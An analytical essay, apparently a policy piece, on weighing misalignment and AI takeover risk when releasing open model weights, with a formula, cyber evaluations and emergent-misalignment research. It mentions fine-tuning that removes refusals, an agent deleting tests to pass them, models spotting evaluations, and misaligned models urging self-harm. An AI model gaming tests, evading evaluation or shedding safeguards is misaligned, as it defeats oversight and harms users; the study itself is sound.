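# Counting misalignment risk when deciding whether to release a model's weights

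## What a decision to release model weights has to weigh

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model. People assessing whether a developer should release a particular model usually compare the benefits of ordinary use with the harm from deliberate misuse. This comparison leaves out the chance that humans lose control of AI systems, which a release may raise or lower.

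### Who holds the weights

Most people use AI models through an app or an application programming interface (API) and never hold the weights, which stay on machines that the developer controls. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, arranges the release options on a scale from most closed to most open. The scale starts with models that nobody outside the company can use, followed by apps, APIs, and APIs that let customers adapt the model on the company's servers. Next are open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, and last are releases of the weights, training data and code without restrictions.

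People often call all downloadable models "open source", which overstates what most developers share. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the training code and data, which developers of "open" models commonly withhold. The weights matter most for risk, though, because anyone who has them can run and change a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Licence terms do little to limit how people use the weights. Meta's licence forbade military use of its models, but Chinese users allegedly put them to military use anyway.

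### What the developer gives up

A developer that hosts its own model can watch how people use it. In a recent case described by CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found people using Claude in ways that could have helped to develop biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this partly because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees. People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware don't need an account, so the developer can't cut off their access by banning one.

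A developer that hosts a model can also run separate programs alongside it, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers for signs of harm. The developer can publish these programs with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call them trivial for a user to disable.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version excessively flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads of it a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Hugging Face could delete its copy, and Bengio and colleagues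 think such deletions deter many casual wrongdoers. Motivated ones can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make users install a corrected version.

The decision is asymmetric because release cannot be undone. A developer that holds back this month can still release the weights next month, with whatever it has learned in between, but one that has already released them cannot act on later bad news. Waiting denies people the model's benefits, but only until the weights are released.

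### Fine-tuning

After a long first stage of training, developers usually run a shorter one that teaches the model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can then train the model further on examples of inputs paired with the outputs they want, repeatedly making small changes to the weights to bring the model's outputs closer to the examples. This is called fine-tuning, and it is one of the main reasons people want weights. It lets them adapt a general model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes for a small fraction of the original cost.

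The procedure works equally well in the other direction. If the examples pair harmful requests with helpful answers, training shifts the weights towards giving such answers and the model refuses less. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models whose tendency to refuse has been removed. The results may include many variants of the same few models, and they show how easy such models are to find rather than how many people use them for harm.

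Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

Developers can make tampering harder. The most promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that fine-tuning has no dangerous knowledge to uncover. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful ability. Filtering has sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological-weapons topics in some experiments, but one attempt on gpt-oss had little effect. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make doing so difficult. An estimate of misuse from an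 open-weight release should therefore describe the model as an attacker would modify it. OpenAI did something like this with its gpt-oss models, fine-tuning them adversarially and reporting that even these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

### Benefits against misuse

The usual calculation has two terms. Write *B* for the benefits of the release and *M* for the deaths from misuse that it causes. To subtract one from the other they need a common unit, so *B* too has to be in lives, which means converting money, convenience and scientific progress into lives at some rate. The conversion is open to dispute, and a good part of any disagreement about the result may really be a disagreement about the rate. The release is worth making when

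*B* − *M* > 0.

Both terms are expected values, so each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. If a release created a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an attack that kills a million people, it would add 100 deaths to *M*.

*B* includes the benefits to users, who can keep sensitive data on their own machines, pay only for computing, and rely on a model that no company can alter or withdraw. Poorer institutions and countries can build on systems they could not have trained themselves. Open-weight models also help defenders. When AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the analysis as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. *M* covers the use of the same models for cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, fraud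 and similar harms.

For a weak model, *M* is close to zero and release is easy to justify. Both terms grow as models become more capable, and the break-even point is the capability level at which they are equal. Where that point lies is disputed. In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed a letter against any ban on open weights, while Anthropic's chief executive has publicly doubted one of the letter's main arguments.

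### Marginal risk

*M* should count only the harm that the release adds. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as how much a release raises the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, reaches step 11 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Suppose another developer then finishes a model that does exactly as well on every such test. An attacker who wants help at that level can already download GLM-5.2, so publishing the new model does almost no harm, even though it is just as dangerous. If public models of this strength lead to 100 expected deaths a year both before and after the new release, the release contributes nothing to *M*.

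The release of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did add to the capabilities already available. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, dates from the days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights in July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average and completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten. It also scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, on a benchmark of how far a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. The marginal cyber risk of publishing Kimi K3 is the harm made possible by its extra ability over GLM-5.2.

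Judging a release by its marginal risk can go wrong in two ways. The first is to treat equal scores as equal risk. At list prices, a full-length run of the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a somewhat weaker open-weight model. A new model as capable as GLM-5.2 at V4-Pro's price would let an attacker make dozens of attempts for the price of one, so it would add risk even if it scored no higher. The second is to compare each release only with the one before. Once Kimi K3 is public, it becomes the new baseline, and the next developer can truthfully say that its model adds only a little risk. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 63% in total. Bengio and colleagues make the same objection, and I know of no version of the marginal test that avoids this problem without also setting some limit on total risk.

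### How far open models trail closed ones

A developer deciding whether to release the weights of one of the strongest closed models has to compare it with the best open-weight model, so the size of the gap between them matters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this gap in May 2026 using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the overall leader was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six months if the open model counts as having caught up only when its estimated score is strictly higher than the older leader's. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and because closed developers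 do not always release their best models.

A general index may be a poor guide to misuse, which depends on particular skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyber ability directly. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for those from January to September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, on which GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older. The seven-month figure comes from long simulated attacks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a newer result from Epoch's own cyber index, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The two organisations use different tests, so the later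 figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened.

A shorter lag reduces *M*. If publishing a frontier model would cause ten deaths a month from misuse, and an equally capable open-weight model will arrive anyway after *g* months, the release is responsible for about 10 × *g* deaths. That is 40 deaths for a lag of four months, 70 for seven months, and 240 for two years. Most of *B* shrinks in the same way, because users would have had an equivalent model a few months later without the release.

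The sum assumes that the monthly toll is constant and that the lag will hold, and either assumption may fail. The toll probably isn't constant, because AISI values the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and a release at the frontier takes that time away. Open developers may also take longer to match the next advance than the lag measured on past models suggests, or they may take less time. AISI says its figures do not predict whether open developers will reproduce the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Kimi K3 was still well short in July, reaching step 17 of the network attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

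### Misalignment and takeover

Everything in *M* starts with a person who wants to do harm. Misalignment is a different source of danger, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A small-scale example is an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) that is told to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests. The worst outcome is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes. Many authors call this "loss of control", and Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction of AI, separate from malicious use.

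Publishing a model's weights could make a takeover less likely because people outside the company can study the model in depth, and some of them may learn how to detect or prevent misalignment. AISI says that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Publishing could also make a takeover more likely because anyone can alter the model, deliberately or through careless fine-tuning, and run it as an agent that no developer or host monitors or can stop. If researchers find a dangerous tendency in a published model, the developer can correct its next model and the copies on its own servers, but not the copies on other people's machines.

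## Setting up the calculation with misalignment included

Published positions on open weights differ on whether misalignment belongs in the sum with *B* and *M*, and most come from companies with money at stake.

### Positions that leave misalignment out

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, have written the most explicit case for leaving misalignment out of the calculation. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers misuse and accidents but omits loss of control, on the grounds that there is "no substantial evidence" that open-weight release makes it worse than proprietary release does. They promise to add loss of control if such evidence appears.

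Tse and colleagues' advice on when to stop a release is harder to reconcile with this. They tell developers to suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line, meaning an outcome they treat as unacceptable, and a footnote lists loss of control as one. They also say that the safety margin around these lines has to be different for open-weight models, because a developer can apply few safeguards after publishing the weights. That is an argument that open release can make loss of control more likely. The red lines alone don't imply this, because they come from a companion framework for both open and closed models, and a model that crosses one could be too dangerous to deploy in any form.

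The omission is also one-sided. Tse and colleagues count alignment and interpretability research among the benefits of open weights, but their list of risks leaves out the possibility that release makes misalignment worse. Thinking Machines, the AI company led by Mira Murati, does something similar at the start of *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, where it lists safety work "in many hands" as a benefit, and misuse and the irreversibility of release as the downsides.

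The July 2026 industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has the same gap. It had 25 signatories on the day it came out, according to Fortune (2026), and 235 nine days later, according to *Open letters about AI development* (2026) by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. In the safety passage Willison quotes, the letter argues that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, whereas open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The passage doesn't address copies of the model that nobody is examining.

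All of these organisations except Concordia AI have a commercial reason to prefer the shorter list of risks. Z.ai and Thinking Machines publish weights, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that people can fine-tune the model Thinking Machines has released on Tinker, the company's customisation service. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computing, so both earn money when more people run their own models. Google and OpenAI sell access to closed models, which makes their signatures a little more surprising. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that both abstained at first and signed over the following weekend.

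### Positions that count it

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days after it came out, the company published a post in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He asked instead for mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He thinks open-weight models potentially carry more of these risks, but he wants testing to settle whether they do. He also rejects the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks they are at least as likely to make it harder.

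Amodei's supporting example is about misuse. He fears that attackers could use a capable model to make a pandemic virus long before defenders could respond. He gives no comparable argument about misalignment, so the post is better evidence that a leading developer thinks alignment belongs in the assessment than of how large the effect is.

Anthropic makes its money from closed models. Axios reported that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those who accused it of using safety to defend that business. Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. Mandatory testing could also help Anthropic, though less directly. A model that strangers can modify is harder to get through a fair test than one that stays on its developer's servers.

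The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than Amodei. Companies can sign this voluntary code, finalized in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online, covers the most advanced models. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory cannot drop loss of control for lack of evidence. The company must estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words, and define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must then add a safety margin for uncertainty, and may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Signatories also accept the precautionary principle for risks where there is too little scientific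 knowledge for a complete assessment.

The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is much broader than AI takeover, since a single runaway copy on a rented server would qualify. An estimate of loss-of-control risk made for the code therefore can't be used directly in a calculation about takeover.

Open-weight models are not exempt from this assessment. Signatories must consider possible sources of risk that include how they distribute the model, how much human oversight it has and how easily an adversary can remove its guardrails. If the release strategy makes fine-tuning possible, safeguards must withstand it, and one suggested measure is to withhold the weights at first. Some of the remedies work badly for open weights. For example, a signatory that finds the risk unacceptable after release may have to withdraw or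 recall the model, which it can't do with published weights. Özcan and colleagues note that the code's drafters recognised how hard it is to monitor open models, and emphasised safeguards, documentation and warnings before release.

The European Commission, which published the code, doesn't sell AI models, though the drafters did take comments from companies that do. A more important limitation here is that signatories judge only whether the risk is acceptable, by comparing it with tiers they have set. The code doesn't ask them to work out whether publishing the weights would help outside researchers reduce the risk of takeover, which could make release the safer choice.

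### Whether missing evidence justifies a zero

Leaving the misalignment term out of a sum is the same as setting it to zero. Tse and colleagues claim only that nobody has shown the effect to be harmful, not that it is zero. The lack of evidence supports a value of zero only to the extent that someone would have been likely to find evidence if the harm were real.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that open release raises the risk of takeover and that it doesn't. Suppose also that, if it did, there would be a 20% chance of substantial evidence by now, and that if it didn't, there would be none. No evidence has turned up. By Bayes' rule, the probability that release raises the risk is now

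0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44.

The lack of evidence has lowered the estimate from 50% to 44%. If researchers had searched well enough to have a 95% chance of finding a real effect, the same lack of evidence would have lowered it to about 5%.

Nobody has searched that well. Tse and colleagues say that open release makes it harder to identify all the risks, and that methods for monitoring released models remain underdeveloped. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores most developers' safety policies near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Testing before release has also become less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous tendency could go unnoticed. Even with better monitoring, there would be no record of past takeovers from which to estimate a rate.

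Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. The warning applies at least as strongly to takeover, because takeover may require more capable systems than anyone has yet released.

There is a better argument for zero than the one Tse and colleagues give. Someone who has no idea whether the gain from outside research or the danger from unsupervised agents is larger might treat the two as cancelling. But this is a claim about the sizes of both effects, so it requires at least a rough estimate of each. It would be an odd coincidence if they cancelled exactly, and because a takeover could kill billions of people, even a small difference between them would matter. If a takeover killed 8 billion people, a net change of one in a million in its probability would change the expected number of deaths by 8,000.

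The multiplication also creates a problem. With a number as large as 8 billion in the formula, a guess at a tiny probability can outweigh all the carefully measured terms, and someone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing the guess. This is a serious objection to putting a single number on the misalignment term, but a weaker one to including the term, since leaving it out amounts to setting it to zero without defending that choice. Giving a range of values is more honest. If the release looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, the person deciding should know that.

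### The formula

*P* is the probability of an AI takeover over some stated period if the developer doesn't release the weights, and *L* is the number of deaths if a takeover happens. *L* can be at most about 8 billion if only people now alive count. Someone who also counts future generations would use a larger *L*, and would have to count those generations in *B* and *M* too.

Release changes *P* in three ways, each with its own symbol:

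- *r* is the fraction of *P* that outside research on the released model removes. If *P* is 10% and *r* is one in a thousand, research lowers the probability of takeover by 0.01 percentage points.
- *a* is the probability of takeover that release adds because people run the model as an agent without oversight.
- *s* is the probability that release adds by changing the pace of AI development and the public's awareness of the risks. It is negative if these changes make takeover less likely.

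Without the release, the expected number of deaths from takeover is *L* × *P*. With it, the probability becomes *P* − *rP* + *a* + *s*, and the expected number of deaths is *L* × (*P* − *rP* + *a* + *s*). Subtracting the second from the first gives the lives that release saves by changing the risk of takeover, *L* × (*rP* − *a* − *s*). This is the misalignment term. It is positive when release makes takeover less likely. Adding it to the usual sum gives

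net lives saved = *B* − *M* + *L* × (*rP* − *a* − *s*).

The release breaks even when this equals zero. Moving *B* and *M* to the other side gives *L* × (*rP* − *a* − *s*) = *M* − *B*, and dividing by *L* gives

*rP* − *a* − *s* = (*M* − *B*) / *L*.

The left side is the net reduction in the probability of takeover, and the right side is the reduction needed to offset any harm from misuse that exceeds the other benefits. Suppose misuse would kill 5,000 people, the other benefits would save 2,000, and *L* is 8 billion. The release is then worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of takeover by more than 3,000 / 8,000,000,000, or about one in 2.7 million. If misuse would instead kill 2,000 people and the other benefits would save 5,000, the right side is negative, and the release is worthwhile as long as it raises the probability of takeover by less than about one in 2.7 million.

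Under this condition, someone can also safely ignore misalignment if they are certain that the absolute value of *rP* − *a* − *s* is smaller than the gap between *B* and *M* divided by *L*. In the example, they would have to be sure that release changes the probability of takeover by less than one in 2.7 million in either direction. A weak model might meet this requirement, since it could neither teach researchers much nor do much as an agent. It is hard to see how anyone could be so sure about a model near the frontier.

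The formula makes two simplifications. It adds the effects together, although research that makes takeover less likely in general would also remove some of the danger from unsupervised agents. The correction for this overlap is *r* × *a*, or one in a billion if *r* is one in a thousand and *a* is one in a million, so it could affect the result only if the larger quantities almost cancelled. The formula also uses the same *L* for every kind of takeover, whether it begins inside a company or with a modified copy on a stranger's computer.

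### Choosing the alternative

Every quantity in the formula except *P* and *L* is a difference between what happens if the developer releases the weights and what happens if it chooses an alternative. *P* describes the alternative. The formula has no meaning until someone specifies the alternative, and changing the alternative changes nearly all the numbers.

| If the developer would otherwise... | *B* and *M* count | *r* and *a* count |
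|---|---|---|
| keep the model to itself | all outside use and all misuse of the model | all outside research on the model, and all unsupervised agents that outsiders run on it |
| offer it as a hosted service | uses that need the weights, such as work on data that can't leave a hospital, and misuse that the company would have prevented | research that needs the weights, and agents that the company would have noticed or stopped |
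| release the weights some months later | use and misuse in those months, and harm that defenders could have prevented with the extra time | the head start for research, and agents that run before the later date |

For a large company, the realistic alternative to releasing the weights is often a hosted service. Release looks both less beneficial and less harmful when compared with a hosted service than with keeping the model secret, because a hosted service already gives customers much of the value and criminals some of the help. A small laboratory that cannot afford to host a large model for the public should instead compare release with not sharing the model or with handing it to someone who can host it. Almost any developer can also delay release. Tse and colleagues say the question is often which release channel is appropriate rather than whether to release, and they cite GLM-5.3, which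 Z.ai gave to vetted security partners before publishing the weights.

Each alternative must account for what other developers would do in the meantime. A rival's similar model would reduce *r* and *a*, just as it reduces *B* and *M*.

The dispute over the industry letter comes partly from comparing openness with different alternatives. The signatories were arguing against restrictions on open-weight models as a category. If a government banned them all, outside researchers would have no new open models to study, so the loss to research could be large. If a developer withholds one model, the loss is much smaller, because researchers can still study every other open model. The letter's claim about research could therefore be entirely right and still be little help in estimating *r* for a single release. Amodei's proposal concerns individual models, which is closer to the developer's question.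 But an alignment test shows how a model behaves, which mainly helps with estimating *a*. It can't show how much outsiders would learn from the weights or how other companies would react to the release.

### How set-ups go wrong

The easiest mistake is to change the alternative to release partway through the calculation. For example, a model might save 900 lives as a hosted service and 1,000 with open weights, while misuse would kill 50 people in the first case and 250 in the second. Before misalignment is counted, release has *B* = 1,000 and *M* = 250 compared with keeping the model secret, a net gain of 750 lives. Compared with the hosted service, it has *B* = 100 and *M* = 200, a net loss of 100. Both results are correct, because release is better than secrecy but worse than hosting, which would save 850 lives on balance.

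Suppose a supporter of release counts all 1,000 lives as the benefit but only 200 deaths as the harm, because a hosted model would have helped some criminals anyway. The total, 800 lives saved, is not the result of any decision that anyone could make. An opponent can make the reverse mistake by taking *B* as 100 and *M* as 250, and find a loss of 150. Including misalignment creates more chances to make this mistake. Someone might credit release with all the safety research done on the model, including work that a hosted service would allow, but count against it only the agents that the service would have stopped.

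Even if the calculation uses the same alternative to release throughout, an effect can be counted twice. This is most likely with alignment research, because it appears in most lists of the benefits of open weights. Anyone who takes *B* from such a list and then adds *rP* counts the same discoveries twice, as scientific progress and as a lower risk of takeover. Defence against cyberattacks can also be counted twice. Tse and colleagues list it as a benefit of openness, and count it again when they say that open models make society more resilient. Double counting is harmless in a framework without arithmetic, but a calculation should either include the lives that defenders save in *B* or subtract them from *M*.

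Agents can also cause harms to be counted twice. If a criminal tells an agent to attack banks and it obeys, the resulting deaths belong in *M*. But if someone deliberately releases an agent with instructions to spread and gain power, and this leads to lasting AI control, the harm is both misuse and takeover. The simplest rule is to sort by outcome, counting every takeover in *a*, whatever the person who started the agent intended, and everything short of takeover in *M*.

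Another error is to compare one-time effects with yearly ones without accounting for how the yearly ones accumulate. Suppose research on the released weights leads to a single discovery that permanently lowers the probability of takeover by ten in a million, while unsupervised agents running on the same weights raise it by two in a million every year. Comparing the reduction with one year's increase makes the good effect look five times as large as the bad. After five years the two are equal, and after ten the bad effect is twice as large.

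The period to use depends on what would have happened without the release. If another developer would have published an equally capable model six months later, anyone wanting to run an unsupervised agent could have used that model from then on. The release therefore adds only half a year of danger, or one in a million. The research gain also shrinks, because outsiders could have studied the other model after six months, and only discoveries that would otherwise have come later or not at all count as benefits of the release. An analyst who cuts off the harm at six months but counts the discovery in full is again comparing harm and benefit against different alternatives.

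## Estimating how much alignment research a release makes possible

Nobody can measure *r*, the fraction of the takeover probability that outside research removes, but we can break it into smaller questions, and there is evidence on some of them. The first is what a researcher can do with a model's weights that a customer of the company's service can't.

### What weights allow

Researchers can measure how often a hosted model deceives people, or how easily a clever prompt gets round its training, by sending it text and reading its replies. A good deal of alignment research can be done this way, but some needs the weights.

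Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, is the clearest example of alignment research that a release makes possible. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Someone with the weights can record these activations and can also steer the model by adding a fixed pattern to them that pushes its behaviour one way. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice until 40.7% of its answers on a general alignment test were misaligned. They then added a pattern linked to honesty in the original model to the fine-tuned model's activations, which reduced the misaligned share to 24.2% with one version of the method and 20.8% with another.

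Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, so researchers can do some of it without the weights. As of June 2025, OpenAI's service let customers upload up to 512 megabytes of examples, pick one of three training methods and adjust a few settings. Customers could see how well the model fitted the examples but not what had changed inside it. This access is too limited for much of the research on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study how misalignment arises and test ways to fix it. Researchers often have to compare training methods, or save copies of the model during training to see when the misalignment appears.

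Researchers also need versions of a model that don't refuse. A refusal hides whether the model could have done what someone asked, so anyone measuring dangerous abilities has to get past it. These versions can also show whether safety training affects how misalignment develops. Companies keep such versions for internal use, and outsiders who have the weights can make their own.

Finally, published weights let other people repeat an experiment exactly. A company can update or withdraw a hosted model, and then nobody can check earlier results. Researchers who tested ChatGPT's mathematics through its website couldn't find out which version they were using. A downloaded model stays the same, which matters most for checking claims that a safety method works.

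### What researchers have done with open models

The best evidence on how much research uses this access is *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. The researchers chose eight families of open models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (April 2024), and searched for papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. They reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family, about 550 in all, and kept the 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. They counted a few of these under more than one family.

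Of these papers, 67% fine-tuned a model, 27% examined a model's internals, 27% compressed a model so that it would run on less hardware, and 16% modified one in some other way. Smaller shares continued a model's general training, combined models or tested them on different chips. The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things.

For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3. Of these, 129 used one of the models, and none did more than prompt it. In a separate search, the team found eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model, all through OpenAI's service.

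The study supports the claim that weights make more kinds of research possible, but it can't show what share of alignment research needs them. The 67% and 27% are shares of papers that Miller and colleagues had already selected for needing weights. Dividing 258 by 550 doesn't give that share either, because many of the rejected papers mentioned a model without using it, and the team also excluded papers that only prompted an open model. Most of the sample isn't about alignment. Much of the fine-tuning taught models chemistry, medicine or Chinese, and some of this work probably speeds up AI development in general.

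Some alignment research also doesn't require access to the weights. In one paper, researchers used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples, which weakened its tendency to refuse.

### Emergent misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task produces bad behaviour far outside it, shows both what outsiders can learn without a model's weights and what they can't. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with insecure code, none of which mentioned the security holes. When they then asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the end of humanity. This matters for safety because companies often fine-tune models and may not look for damage in areas unrelated to the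 training.

The size of the effect depends on the questions used to measure it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked to show interesting behaviour, but only 6% were misaligned on the 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

GPT-4o is a closed model, and Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in it without its weights, by training it through OpenAI's service. Explaining what happens inside the model did require the weights, and the first detailed account came from OpenAI itself. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a smaller program that learns to describe a model's activations as a mixture of a few items from a large dictionary, in this case one of 2.1 million.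 Each item, called a feature, is a pattern of activations that often corresponds to a recognisable idea.

The researchers compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, picked the 1,000 that looked most promising, and strengthened or weakened each one to see how it affected misalignment. The feature with the most control over misalignment was one they labelled "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the problem in the misaligned models. They also found that fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples fully removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

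Wang and colleagues needed GPT-4o's activations and part of its training data, so no outsider could have done this study. They also had refusal-free versions of OpenAI's models. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, the refusal-free version became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. When they trained o3-mini by rewarding bad answers, the refusal-free version became much more misaligned than the ordinary one. Safety training seems to give some protection in the second case but none in the first.

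Outside researchers have used open models to take the explanation further. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026), working at Oxford, studied Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. They subtracted the average activations behind aligned answers from the average behind misaligned ones to get a single "persona" direction. When they added this direction to a related model that had never had the harmful training, 2.83% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction. When they removed it from a misaligned model, the rate fell from 21% to 10%.

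They also compared two ways of training the 32-billion-parameter model on the same insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time when trained with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, and 0.3% of the time when all of its weights were adjusted. A company's fine-tuning service wouldn't have let them make this comparison.

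Drake and Eberstadt's most useful finding may be a warning about an obvious way to prevent misalignment, which is to push the model away from the persona direction during training. When they tried this with bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%, and the result held in three separate training runs. A developer that had adopted the remedy without testing it on several kinds of data could have made its model worse. The experiments cover one family of models, and some of the other results rest on a single run.

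Schreiber and Goldstein could do more with open models than with GPT-4o in the same study. They trained 12 open models and GPT-4o on insecure code. They saved a copy of each open model every few training steps and found that a model usually learned the coding task before it became misaligned. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, they could avoid it by stopping early and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned. They couldn't save such copies of GPT-4o, so the best they could do was make each training step much smaller, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

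*BLOCK-EM* (2026) found a small set of features that control emergent misalignment and discouraged the model from strengthening them during fine-tuning. This cut the misalignment by up to 95%, though it returned when training went on long enough.

Despite all this activity, researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Each explanation rests on different models, data and methods, so nobody can test one against another. Domingues and colleagues tried to provide a common basis for comparison by training eight open models on 13 datasets and scoring each on eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways.

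Some findings also turn out to be artifacts of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an initial finding that a few good examples repaired a misaligned model almost at once, then traces most of the effect to differences in the length of the answers. A count of papers therefore overstates how much researchers have learned. But catching such errors takes more experiments on the same models, and published weights make those much easier.

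### Gemma Scope

Weights alone don't let outsiders do all the research that a company's own researchers can. Training sparse autoencoders for every layer of a model is expensive, and Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) say in *Gemma Scope* that the cost has limited this kind of research outside industry. Google DeepMind had already published the weights of its Gemma 2 models, and with Gemma Scope it added autoencoders for every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions and for some layers of the 27-billion version.

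A second release, Gemma Scope 2, covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used these free tools to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model, which is close to what Wang and colleagues did at OpenAI.

The autoencoders would be of little use without the weights, since they work on activations that only someone running the model can record. The weights are also less useful without such tools, because outsiders then have to build their own, and few can afford to do so for a large model. Two releases of equally capable models can therefore have different values of *r*, and a developer can raise *r* by publishing more than the weights. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about training data, which none of the models in their study came with. Researchers who have it can trace a model's behaviour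 back to what it learned from.

### How much of the work happens outside the companies

In 2023, supporters of open release argued that outsiders probably did most alignment work already. This was plausible, though nobody had counted. They reasoned that the largest companies had perhaps 50 people each working on alignment and interpretability, while thousands of students and hobbyists were experimenting with models such as Llama.

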